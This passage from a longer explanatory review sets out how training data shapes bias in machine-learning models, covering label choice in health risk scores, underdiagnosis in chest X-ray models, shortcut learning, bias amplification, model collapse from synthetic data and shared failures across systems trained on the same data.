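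More records of Black patients would not have solved this, because the software would only have learned to predict their low bills more precisely. Changing the label did help. The researchers trained new models on the hospital's records, changing only the label. The highest-risk group was 14.1 per cent Black when the label was total cost, and 26.7 per cent Black when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. This comparison is a better guide than the simulation to what a new label can achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no model could know in advance.

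The manufacturer confirmed the bias using national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 86 per cent according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, or 84 per cent according to HealthExec.

### Labels that record unequal treatment

The hospital's bills were accurate but a poor measure of need. Other labels are wrong more often for some groups. The University of Birmingham article on biased health data gives an example from kidney medicine. For more than two decades, doctors used a race "correction" that overestimated Black patients' kidney function, and some of those patients could not get dialysis or a transplant as a result. A model trained on those records would learn the same error, however many Black patients the records included.

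Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, looked for a similar problem in X-rays. They trained models on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 separately, and on all three combined. They defined a group's underdiagnosis rate as the share of its ill patients whom the model labelled "no finding", meaning that the image shows no disease.

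In MIMIC-CXR, the models wrongly marked ill patients as healthy more often when the patients were women, Black or Hispanic, under 20, or on Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people with low incomes. Women supplied 48 per cent of the images, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the result for women. The models were also less likely to wrongly mark healthy people in these groups as ill. Random errors would have raised both rates, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the models selectively underdiagnose these patients. They suspect that the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports, already contained the doctors' own underdiagnosis.

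Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argue that the experiment cannot support this conclusion. One reason is that some groups are healthy more often than others. In CheXpert, 7 per cent of white women over 40 have the label "no finding", against 15 per cent of those under 40. For Black women the figures are 9 and 21 per cent. A model that has correctly learned this difference will give young patients higher "no finding" scores. With one cut-off for everybody, it will mark more young patients as healthy, both correctly and incorrectly, and will wrongly mark fewer of them as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this pattern, which can arise even if every label is correct.

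The researchers split each dataset at random, so any mistakes by doctors also appear in the test labels. Suppose doctors missed the disease in 20 of 100 ill Black patients, and the dataset lists those 20 as healthy. A model that detected the disease in those 20 would be marked wrong on all of them, so it would score worse than a less fair model that repeated the doctors' mistakes.

Bernhardt and colleagues say that nobody can tell from these data where the gap comes from; they do not say that the models are fair. In a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) also called for studies of this kind to allow for other differences between groups. A young woman with pneumonia whom the model marks as healthy is in danger whatever the cause of the gap, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the groups differ only in how common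 disease is, the developer can reweight the training data or adjust the cut-offs, but if doctors mislabelled one group, someone has to relabel the images.

Later results have not settled the dispute. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a newer type of model, trained on images and text, on MIMIC-CXR. The model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. Groups with more underdiagnosis again had less overdiagnosis, as both explanations predict.

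### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that works in the training data only because of an incidental association. For instance, hospitals often print a tag in the corner of an X-ray. If one hospital's patients are mostly very ill, a model can learn to use that hospital's tag as a sign of disease. Shortcuts can also earn good benchmark scores. Paullada and colleagues describe language models that passed reading tests even when researchers had scrambled the words or removed part of the question.

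Bissoto and colleagues deliberately created shortcuts in their 2025 study of chest X-rays. They added a fake hospital tag to as many as 80 per cent of the training images that showed an enlarged heart, and to 20 per cent of the others. A model that relied only on the tag would be right 80 per cent of the time on images tagged at those rates, but only half the time on the test images, where the tag was equally common with and without the disease. They added bright vertical lines in the same way. An audit that grouped the images by the lines found a gap in accuracy, but missed a much larger one caused by the tag.

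Shortcuts cause demographic bias when the mark a model relies on is more common in one group's images. If everyone from one district attends the hospital that tags its images, healthy people from that district will get more false alarms. Adding more of the hospital's patients would not help if most of them were also ill. The developer would need tagged images of healthy people, or images without tags.

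Medical scans can also contain cues to a patient's race. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* (2022), a review of scan-reading software, describes experiments by Banerjee and colleagues in which models identified patients' self-reported race from scans, even when the images were too degraded for experts to recognise them as medical scans. A developer therefore cannot keep race out of a model by deleting it from the records. However, the experiments do not show that models built for diagnosis rely on race.

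### Groups for whom the task is harder

Some gaps in accuracy would remain even if labels were perfect and models learned no shortcuts. Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. Jones and colleagues conclude that a disease may not be equally predictable in every group, so unequal accuracy does not by itself prove that a model is biased.

A model can even be less accurate for the larger group. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in CheXpertPlus, an expanded version of CheXpert. It caught 59 per cent of them in images taken with the X-ray beam passing from back to front, but 46 per cent in front-to-back images, which were more than five times as common in the test set. Front-to-back images are harder to judge because they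 magnify the heart. Radiographers mostly use this view for patients who are too ill to stand, so any group that tends to reach hospital late will have more of these images and, on average, less accurate results.

In Rolf and colleagues' formula, this kind of difficulty is part of the last term, the error that remains however much data the developer collects. A curator can still reduce that error by collecting different information, such as a second view of each patient.

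### Rare patterns lost in training

Two developers can train on the same dataset and get models with different accuracy gaps between groups. In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), Hooker argues that researchers blame data too readily and overlook the choices developers make when they build a model. One such choice is how long to train. Common patterns affect the average loss most, so a model tends to learn them first. If training stops early, the model may not yet have learned the rare ones.

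Using differential privacy can also make a model less accurate for small groups. Differential privacy is a set of techniques that prevent a model from revealing any one person's data. The usual method limits how far each example can change the model's parameters and then adds random noise. Patterns shared by thousands of examples survive the noise, but it can obscure those that appear in only a few. Compressing a model, for example to fit it on a phone, can have a similar effect. Developers delete some of the parameters or store them less precisely, and they usually check only overall accuracy, which can hide a large loss for a small group.

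This cause depends partly on allocation, because rare patterns are most at risk. But matching the dataset to the population would not prevent it, because a small minority represented in proportion will still have few examples, and the developer's choices will affect how much the model learns from them.

### When new data make a model worse

Developers who have too few examples of a group or disease often add data from another source. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, explain why this can make the model worse. A larger dataset usually helps, but the added data may also make the dataset less representative of the patients the model will serve.

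Suppose a hospital has *n*₁ records of its own and adds records from a second source until it has *n*. In the simplest version of their model, the mismatch between the training data and the hospital's patients is a weighted average:

mismatch = (*n*₁ ÷ *n*) × *d*₁ + (1 − *n*₁ ÷ *n*) × *d*₂

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ measure how much each source differs from those patients. If the hospital has 1,000 records with a *d* of 0.1 and adds 3,000 with a *d* of 0.5, the mismatch rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

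Whether accuracy falls depends on how much the model gains from the extra records. In an invented example where the error is 3 ÷ √*n* plus a fifth of the mismatch, the added records would raise the error from 0.115 to 0.127. If their *d* were only 0.2, the error would fall to 0.082.

With the distance measures that Shen and colleagues use, the mismatch between the combined data and the target is never larger than the weighted average of the individual sources' mismatches. It can be smaller because sources can differ from the target in opposite directions. For example, the patients of a children's hospital and those of a geriatric hospital are both unlike the patients of a general hospital, but the two groups combined are less unlike them.

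The researchers tested the idea by predicting which patients would die, using eICU, a collection of about 200,000 intensive-care records from 208 American hospitals. Adding another hospital's records sometimes lowered accuracy overall or for the worst-served group, and the effect on fairness was hard to predict. A hospital with 11 possible partners could combine them in 2,047 ways, which is too many to try. The researchers therefore suggest estimating how much each partner's data differ from the hospital's own and adding the most similar first.

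Rolf and colleagues saw the same effect in reverse when they left out the largest source of skin images and results on the other sources improved. Pooling can also raise average accuracy without removing a gap between groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' models for the combined X-ray collection scored an average of 0.859, compared with 0.805 to 0.835 for the separate collections, though the combined models predicted only 8 labels instead of 14 or 15. Women and patients under 20 still had the highest underdiagnosis rates.

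### Failures that demographic labels miss

*Bias in the Machine* (2026), an article on AI ethics, restates two conditions that Hooker sets for correcting the data for a group. The developer must know in advance which attributes are responsible for the harm, and must have complete and reliable labels for them. CheXpertPlus is much better documented than most health datasets, so it is a good test of whether better records would be enough.

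In their 2026 study, Bissoto and colleagues grouped 22,281 test images from CheXpertPlus by recorded details, such as sex, age, ethnicity, other illnesses and the angle of the X-ray. They also divided the images into 15 clusters formed by a program, as in their 2025 study. The model's accuracy ranged from 80 to 94 per cent across the recorded groups and from 61 to 92 per cent across the clusters. The proportion of enlarged hearts it detected ranged from 39 to 60 per cent across the recorded groups and from 10 to 98 per cent across the clusters.

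The program sorts images into clusters partly by the model's predictions, which explains some of the wider range. In the least accurate cluster, the model had classed almost every image as showing an enlarged heart, so it correctly identified 98 per cent of the enlarged hearts but also wrongly flagged 98 per cent of the normal ones.

In one cluster that contained many men with a high body-mass index, the model detected only about 10 per cent of enlarged hearts, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points. Another cluster with low accuracy included many patients with pacemakers, and the team suspected that the model was using the device as a shortcut. They retrained it to make fewer errors on that cluster, and its accuracy on pacemaker cases, averaged over people with and without enlarged hearts, rose from 70.0 to 73.2 per cent. Only 200 of the test images had pacemaker annotations, so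 the improvement could be due to chance.

The clusters were related most strongly to how the X-ray was taken, and only weakly to sex and ethnicity. Some matched no recorded characteristic. An audit by demographic group would therefore have missed many of the largest failures, though it would have found some real differences. The model was right about 83 per cent of Black patients, against 87 per cent of all patients. It detected 60 per cent of enlarged hearts in Black patients, against 47 per cent overall. For this disease at least, its lower accuracy for Black patients came from false alarms, the opposite of underdiagnosis.

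### Curation and centralisation

Critics of centralised datasets can reply that most of these causes also enter through curation, because curators choose the labels and sources as well as the people. Paullada and colleagues trace many shortcuts to badly designed tasks and vague instructions to annotators. They also discuss a dataset for predicting sexual orientation from photographs of faces. A later audit found that a model trained on it had learned to detect stereotypical grooming and self-presentation. More balanced photographs would not have fixed that dataset, because its creators were trying to predict something that cannot be inferred from a face.

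The reply works for labels, shortcuts and badly matched sources, but not for training time, privacy techniques or compression, which developers choose after the dataset is complete. A curator is also not to blame when a disease is harder to see in some bodies.

Faults of curation can occur without centralisation. Obermeyer and colleagues cite an actuarial society's evaluation of the ten most widely used programs for predicting health risk, which judged them all by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies had built similar tools. These organisations could all choose cost as a label without sharing a dataset, because bills were easy to obtain and seemed a reasonable measure of health. Similarly, if doctors across a country underdiagnose a group, every hospital's records will contain the error.

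Centralisation does more harm where separate datasets would have had different faults. Hospitals differ in their tags, scanners and patients, so models trained separately at ten hospitals might learn ten different shortcuts, while models trained on one shared collection can all learn the same one. Merging sources can also create a shortcut that none of them had alone. In Rolf and colleagues' skin data, every image from the largest source showed a benign lesion, so a model could learn to treat anything distinctive about that source's images as a sign that a lesion was benign. Finally, no single mixture of sources can closely match the patients of every clinic that uses the resulting models.

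Labelling software can centralise curation even when the images come from different places. Different hospitals collected MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, but the same program labelled both, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that women and younger patients had the highest underdiagnosis rates in both. In ChestX-ray14, which was labelled by a different program, the rates were highest for men and people over 80. The program may not be the reason for this difference, because ChestX-ray14 comes from a research hospital that admits only patients with illnesses under study, and its test set included just 37 images of people over 80 labelled "no finding". But at the time of the study, nobody had checked whether such programs label reports equally accurately for every group. If they do not, two datasets labelled by the same program could contain the same mistakes even if they have no patients in common.

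## Reproducing a bias and amplifying it

A model can harm a group without being less accurate for its members, by linking the group with some attribute. Suppose 70 per cent of the nurses in a set of training pictures are women. A model trained on those pictures reproduces the association between women and nursing if it labels 70 per cent of the nurses in similar new pictures as women, and amplifies it if it labels 85 per cent as women. Matching a centralised dataset to the population may therefore not be enough, because models trained on it could still be more stereotyped than the population is.

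### Measuring amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, proposed a measure that later studies have adapted. It begins with a bias score for each activity and sex:

bias score = (pictures of the activity with that sex) ÷ (pictures of the activity with either sex)

amplification = bias score in the model's predictions − bias score in the training data

Researchers calculate the amplification for the majority sex in each activity, then average over the activities. In an invented example, the training data have 100 pictures of gardening, 60 of them with women, and 100 of cycling, 70 with men. The model labels 75 of 100 new gardeners as women and 66 of 100 new cyclists as men. The amplification is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15 for gardening and 0.66 − 0.70 = −0.04 for cycling, so the average is 0.055.

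Zhao and colleagues applied the measure to imSitu, a collection of web photographs labelled with an activity and the person doing it. Women were 67 per cent of the cooks in the training pictures and 84 per cent in the model's predictions. The paper's summary reports this as a disparity that grew from 33 to 68 per cent, roughly the difference between women's and men's shares. Over 212 activities, the average amplification was 5 percentage points, rising to 7.2 points for activities in which one sex made up at least 70 per cent of the people. However, fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

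These figures come from a 2017 model that correctly named both the activity and the people or things involved only about 24 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues reduced the amplification by adjusting the model's answers so that the sex ratio for each activity stayed close to the ratio in the training data. Average amplification on the test pictures fell from 4.2 to 2.5 points, and accuracy hardly changed. However, the adjustment only brings the model closer to the ratio in the data, so even a perfect version would still label two-thirds of the cooks as female.

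The measure also gives misleading results when one sex dominates the whole dataset. If men are 75 per cent of all the people pictured, an object that appears with men 60 per cent of the time is associated with women. A model that raised the figure to 70 per cent would weaken that association, but the formula would count the change as amplified bias towards men. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) describes a later version by Wang and Russakovsky that accounts for such differences in base rates.

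### Picking the likelier answer

A model can amplify a bias even though training rewards it for fitting its data. Much of the amplification can come from the last step, in which the model turns probabilities into a single answer. Suppose a model has learned that 70 per cent of nurses are women, and a picture shows a nurse from behind, with no clue to the person's sex. The model's best estimate is a 70 per cent chance that the nurse is a woman. If it must give one answer and always picks the likelier one, it will answer "woman" for every such picture, so a 70:30 association becomes 100:0 in its answers.

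Always picking the more likely answer also gives the highest accuracy, which here is 70 per cent. A model that answered "woman" at random in 70 per cent of cases would keep the original ratio but would be right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58).

Most pictures contain some evidence of gender, which limits the effect. If 80 of every 100 pictures of nurses make the person's gender clear and 20 give no clue, the model will label 56 + 20 = 76 nurses as women instead of 70. On this simple account, the rise from 67 to 84 per cent among cooks would require about half of the pictures to give no clue. Real pictures vary in how much evidence they give, but the example shows why a model that is worse at detecting that evidence would rely more on stereotypes.

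Chatbots and image generators usually sample their outputs, which means drawing them at random according to the learned probabilities. A language model that has learned a 70:30 association in favour of "she" will then write "she" about 70 per cent of the time. Developers can make the most probable output more frequent by lowering a setting called the temperature, *T*. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 the ratio stays at 70:30, and at 0.5 it becomes about 84:16.

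### When amplification appears

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, used artificial groups to set the bias exactly. They randomly divided the categories in standard image collections into two classes, which the model had to tell apart. They then inverted the colours of some pictures, for instance 20 per cent in one class and 80 per cent in the other. Inverted pictures stood in for a demographic group. The inversion was unrelated to what a picture showed, but a model could easily detect it and use it to guess the class.

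The models consistently amplified the bias when inversion was more common in one class but did not match the class perfectly, and the amplification generally increased as the bias in the data grew. They did not amplify it when inversion was equally common in both classes, because there was no association to exaggerate, or when inversion matched the class perfectly, because the association was already as strong as possible.

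Hall and colleagues found that amplification depended heavily on whether the class or the group was easier to recognise. Amplification was strongest early in training, when the models relied on the inversion because it was easier to recognise than the object, and it declined as they learned to recognise the objects. When the team swapped the roles, so that the models had to detect inversion and the object served as the group, the models weakened the bias early in training. In another test, the team blended a picture indicating the class with one indicating the group. The models weakened the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when that picture was prominent.

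Model size and the amount of training data had less regular effects. Very small models amplified the bias strongly, apparently because they could learn only the easy cue. Medium-sized models amplified it least, and larger models, which could use both cues, amplified it more than medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification, but models trained on very little data also amplified less, perhaps because they had not learned the association well.

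If these results carry over to people, amplification should be worst where a person's sex or age is easier to detect than whatever the model is meant to classify. The experiments cannot confirm this because inverted and ordinary pictures differ in a single obvious way, while the differences between people are less simple. They also covered only classifiers with two possible outputs.

### The dispute over image generators

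Image generators sample, so the argument about picking the likelier answer does not directly apply to them. But they can still appear to amplify bias. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion with its training data, the English part of LAION-5B. They typed in four short prompts for each of 62 occupations, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and made 500 pictures per prompt. A version of CLIP judged whether each face looked male or female. The team then measured how much further the generated pictures were from an even split than the training pictures:

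amplification = |women's share of generated pictures − 50| − |women's share of training pictures − 50|

Women were 25 per cent of the engineers in the training pictures but 10 per cent in the generated ones. The gap from an even split therefore grew from 25 to 40 percentage points, an amplification of 15 points. The average amplification across all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

Seshadri and colleagues then looked at how the captions were worded. People tend to mention someone's sex when it is unexpected. Captions stated the sex of 68 per cent of female mechanics but only 30 per cent of male ones. Women appeared in 40 per cent of the pictures whose captions mentioned an engineer's sex, but in 10 per cent of the engineer pictures whose captions did not, the same share as in the generated pictures. The test prompts never mentioned sex, so they resembled only the captions that left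 it out.

The team repeated the comparison with training captions that were more like the prompts. The table gives the average amplification for version 1.4 of the generator.

| Training pictures used for comparison | Amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that do not state the person's sex | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
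| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification had disappeared. When the team instead used the original training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure makes the generator look less biased than it is, because some captions state the person's sex, as in "female mechanic", and leave little room for bias. For captions that did not state it, amplification was 2.05 points.

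Some amplification therefore remains unexplained. With prompts that began "A portrait photo of", amplification was still 8.72 points after both adjustments. The generator also interprets prompts with part of CLIP, whose training data OpenAI has not published, so nobody can tell how much of the bias came from that data. The team left out occupations in which the majority sex changed between the training and generated pictures.

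A person who types "engineer" still gets men in nine out of ten pictures, but this does affect what a curator should do. Adding pictures captioned "female engineer" would raise women's share of the training data but might do little to change the results for the prompt "engineer". The curator would need more pictures of women captioned only "engineer", and Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble what users type.

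### How rare cases disappear over generations

Models' outputs now end up in the training data of later models, because people publish them on the web and developers deliberately generate text for training. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the damage this can do over several generations "model collapse". Models first lose the rare parts of the original data, and later their outputs have little variety and little resemblance to that data.

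Rare cases can disappear even if every model learns its data perfectly. For example, a dataset of 1,000 texts might contain just one about a festival in a small village.

1. A model trained on the dataset learns that the festival has a probability of 1 in 1,000.
2. A developer samples 1,000 new texts from the model. On average one will be about the festival, but the chance that none is equals 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.
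3. If none is, the next model, trained only on the new texts, gives the festival a probability of zero and will never write about it.
4. If one or more are, the festival survives, but it faces the same risk in the next round.

| Texts on the subject in the original 1,000 | Lost after 1 round | Lost after 5 rounds | Lost after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 4% | 18% |

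The expected number of festival texts stays at one, so no single round favours common subjects. Subjects are still lost because a subject can recover from a low count but not from zero. If the rounds continue long enough, only one subject will remain, and the chance that it is a given subject equals that subject's original share. Even with faithful sampling, a 70:30 association eventually becomes 100:0 with a probability of 70 per cent, or 0:100 with a probability of 30 per cent.

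When each model is trained on the previous model's output, words can be lost by chance, though with large datasets this takes a very long time. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the time before a word is forgotten grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original text. A dialect with a million examples is therefore in little danger from chance alone, but one with five could disappear quickly.

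Real models also make errors of their own. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting model on that replacement. They repeated the process for nine generations and measured perplexity on real articles, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Fine-tuning on real text had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34, but it later rose by 20 to 28 points when they kept none of the original data. When they included a random 10 per cent of the original articles in each round, performance fell only slightly.

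The models in this experiment generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, rather than by sampling freely. Some of the loss therefore probably came from the same preference for likely answers that turns 70:30 into 100:0. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) supports this connection, finding that the growth of bias over repeated training depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

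### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that most collapse experiments discard the old data each round, whereas on the web new text is added to the old. They trained series of small language models on short children's stories. When they replaced the previous dataset with the stories each model generated, errors on the original kind of story rose with every round. When they added the new stories to all the earlier data instead, errors stayed level or fell.

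They also proved how error grows in a simple model that fits a straight-line relationship to its data. If synthetic data replace the old data, each round adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate, the *i*th round makes up only 1/*i* of the dataset and adds error in proportion to 1/*i*². The total error then stays bounded however many rounds there are, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

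This is a good answer to the prediction that models will become useless, but a weaker one to the worry about small groups. The proof limits the average error but not the loss of rare subjects. In an experiment with pictures of faces, the accumulated data preserved variation between men and women, but the generated faces no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. Accumulation also dilutes the original data, so after ten equal rounds, a subject that appears only in the original texts will have a tenth of its former share. The text experiment did not test whether human variety survives, because its original data were children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

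### Measurements of demographic bias

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) extend the concern from rare cases to fairness, arguing that training on synthetic data amplifies bias as earlier models' outputs enter later training sets. Advocates have taken up the argument, and the Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) lists such feedback as one of four ways AI systems harm women. The examples in its summary are evidence of biased outputs but not of a feedback loop. In one, GPT-4 rated panic disorder as a more likely diagnosis for a patient with a blood clot in the lung when the patient was a woman.

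Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, measured the loop directly. They trained a small version of Alibaba's Qwen on 27,752 human-written biographies, split equally among 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies and trained it on those, for five rounds. In one setup, the model continued the first 30 tokens of each real biography, so about half the text was synthetic on average. In the other, it wrote whole biographies when given three real examples.

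After each round, the team gave the model real biographies it had not seen and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession they subtracted its accuracy for women from its accuracy for men, and combined the 28 differences:

gap = √((*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*₂₈²) ÷ 28)

For comparison, they gave another copy of the model further rounds of training on the human biographies alone.

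| Further rounds | Human text only | Real openings, synthetic endings | Wholly synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 |

In the version with real openings, the changes often followed stereotypes. The model was 9 percentage points more accurate for female nurses than for male nurses at the start, and 43 points more accurate at the end. For attorneys, the accuracy gap favoured men and grew from 21 to 49 points. The gap did not widen for every profession, and for physicians it shrank slightly.

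Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model shows clear signs of collapse. The comparison with human text partly supports this. After four further rounds of training, the model trained on human text scored 34.6 per cent on a standard test of general knowledge and the one trained on synthetic endings scored 33.8 per cent, both down from 42.1, but only the synthetic text had widened the gap between the sexes.

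By the fifth round, the gap in the wholly synthetic version had narrowed to near its starting point. By then the model was also naming professions less accurately, and its score on the knowledge test was 24.6 per cent, which is what guessing would give. The gap may therefore have narrowed because the model had become worse at the task for everyone.

The team used one small model and studied only gender in English biographies. Gerstgrasser and colleagues recommend mixing the full human dataset back in, but the team did not do this, so the experiment does not show whether it would have kept the gap from widening. *Data Feedback Loops* suggests it would help, since its analysis links a larger share of human-labelled data to greater stability.

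### One model's output as a shared dataset

Synthetic data can also increase a group's presence in training data. Indian languages together make up less than 1 per cent of Common Crawl. In *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) used language models to produce about 540 billion tokens in ten of these languages. In controlled tests, models trained on this text performed nearly as well as one trained on real data. The team's quality checks include a test for stereotyped word associations involving gender, caste and religion.

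However, about 70 per cent of the text that passed the checks was based on English web documents, which the models rewrote in Indian languages as textbook chapters, stories and other formats. A larger allocation for Telugu or Bengali therefore does not mean that the dataset contains more writing by Telugu or Bengali speakers.

Another 55 billion tokens are translations of Cosmopedia, a public collection of 25 billion English tokens written by a single model, Mixtral. In this new kind of centralised dataset, the creators chose the prompts and source documents, and Mixtral wrote the text and filled in whatever the prompts left open. Any group that Mixtral seldom mentioned, or mentioned only in certain jobs, will be scarce or stereotyped in the training data of every developer who uses the collection. Demand for such text may grow, as developers are now proposing to train language models entirely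 on synthetic text. *It's All Training* (2026) presents one such recipe.

Developers who generate training data with the same model share a source, even if their datasets have no files in common. If a hundred companies each ask the model for 10,000 biographies of nurses, a search for duplicate sentences across their datasets may find none. But unless their prompts specify otherwise, all hundred datasets will have roughly the same proportion of women.

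Sharing a dataset also means that every model trained on it is affected by the same chance omissions. In the village festival example, a generated dataset of 1,000 texts has a 37 per cent chance of omitting the festival. If ten developers train on that dataset, there is the same 37 per cent chance that all ten models will be trained without any mention of the festival. If each developer generated a separate dataset, the chance that all ten would omit it is 0.37¹⁰, or about 1 in 20,000. Using ten different generators could also protect against omissions peculiar to one of them, which is part of the reason Manoj and colleagues give for using several models.

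In practice the protection is weaker, because generators trained on the same web text may all give the festival too low a probability. For some languages, the team also found only one model that was good enough to write from source documents. For Oriya, that model was Meta's Llama 3.3. Most collapse experiments train a model on its own outputs, and *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied the long-term effects of deliberately training different models on one another's outputs.

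## When systems built on the same data fail the same people

If a bank's software wrongly turns down a loan application, the applicant can try another bank. But according to the fourth premise of the case against centralised datasets, models that share data also share failures, so the second bank's software may make the same mistake. A shared dataset could do this kind of harm without making any single model less accurate, so testing models one at a time would miss it.

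Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can ruin a crop that everyone has planted. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened it to cover different systems that share components, such as training data. They were concerned that monoculture might cause outcome homogenisation, in which the same people get bad outcomes from every system more often than the systems' separate failure rates would predict. Monoculture and outcome homogenisation can each occur without the other; for example, employers who share a prejudice may all reject the same person without using software.

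### Measuring shared failure

Bommasani and colleagues measure outcome homogenisation with a ratio:

homogenisation = (share of people whom every system fails) ÷ (failure rate of system 1 × failure rate of system 2 × …)

The product on the right is the share of people whom every system would fail if failures were independent, meaning that one system failing a person made the others neither more nor less likely to fail that person. A ratio of 1 matches independence, and a higher ratio means that the systems all fail the same people more often than they would by chance.

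Suppose three voice assistants each misunderstand 10 per cent of the same 10,000 people. If their failures were independent, all three would be expected to misunderstand 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 per cent, or 10 people. If all three misunderstand 200 people, or 2 per cent, the ratio of observed to expected shared failures is 0.02 ÷ 0.001 = 20. Each assistant still fails 1,000 people, so its accuracy is the same in both cases, but 190 more people have no assistant that works for them.

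The ratio means little without the percentages behind it, because its maximum depends on how often each system fails. If three systems each fail 10 per cent of people, the ratio can be at most 100, when all three fail exactly the same people. If each fails half, the maximum is 4. Researchers must also decide what counts as a failure. For a voice assistant it is an error, but for a job application, where there may be no agreed right answer, it could be any rejection.

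Bommasani and colleagues also measure homogenisation for groups, by using each group's failure rates in place of individual outcomes. Suppose three systems each fail 20 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another group of the same size. The overall failure rate is 15 per cent, and the group ratio is

((0.2³ + 0.1³) ÷ 2) ÷ 0.15³ = 1.33

If failures are independent within each group, the ratio for individuals is also 1.33. A demographic bias that doubles one group's failure rate in every system therefore produces only mild homogenisation by itself. A ratio of 20 would require the systems to tend to fail the same people within each group.

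### The data-sharing experiment

Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems with shared components will more often fail the same people. To test it for shared training data, they used three datasets in which each person has several outcomes to predict.

| Dataset | Size | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 loan contracts | Whether the loan was good or bad; whether it exceeded 2,000 |
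| ACS PUMS, an American census survey | 3.6 million people | Employment; income relative to the poverty line; health insurance |
| LSAC, records of American law students | 21,790 students | Passing the bar exam; above-average grades at law school |

The team trained one model per outcome in two ways. With identical samples, they trained all the models on the same random sample of people. With separate samples, they drew two or three times as many people and divided them randomly among the models, so that each model was trained on as many people as before but shared none with the others. They repeated this with different sample sizes and four types of model: logistic regression, support vector machines, gradient-boosted decision trees and small neural networks. Each result was the average of 25 trials, with five training runs on each of five random samples.

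Training models on identical samples generally led to more homogenisation than training them on separate ones, across all the datasets and types of model. The error rates were nearly the same either way, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. For logistic regression on the census data, however, separate samples sometimes gave a ratio as high or higher. Few people are failed by every model, so a handful of cases can change the ratio substantially.

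Bommasani and colleagues compared the ratio for individuals with the ratio for nine racial categories in the census data. The individual ratio was consistently higher, and the racial ratio stayed near 1. The researchers conclude that an audit by race could miss people whom every system fails. The models may still have treated races unequally, since even a twofold gap in failure rates between races can leave the racial ratio close to 1.

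The effect of sharing also shrank as the samples grew. Chance omissions, like the village festival missing from a generated dataset, would explain this. If a small shared sample happens to include nobody with an unusual working life, every model trained on it lacks an example, whereas separate samples are unlikely to all have the same gap. In large samples, such omissions are so rare that sharing makes almost no difference.

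The experiment's main limitation as evidence about centralised datasets is that its separate samples all came from the same larger dataset, so the same curator had chosen whom to include, what to record and how to label it. If the census survey never reached a certain kind of household, no sample would contain one. The experiment therefore compared models trained on the same records with models trained on different records from the same curator. A test of the fourth premise would compare models that share one team's dataset with models trained on datasets that different teams had collected under different rules. The effect could be larger than the one Bommasani and colleagues found, because different teams make different omissions, or there could be hardly any effect if the teams all overlook the same people.

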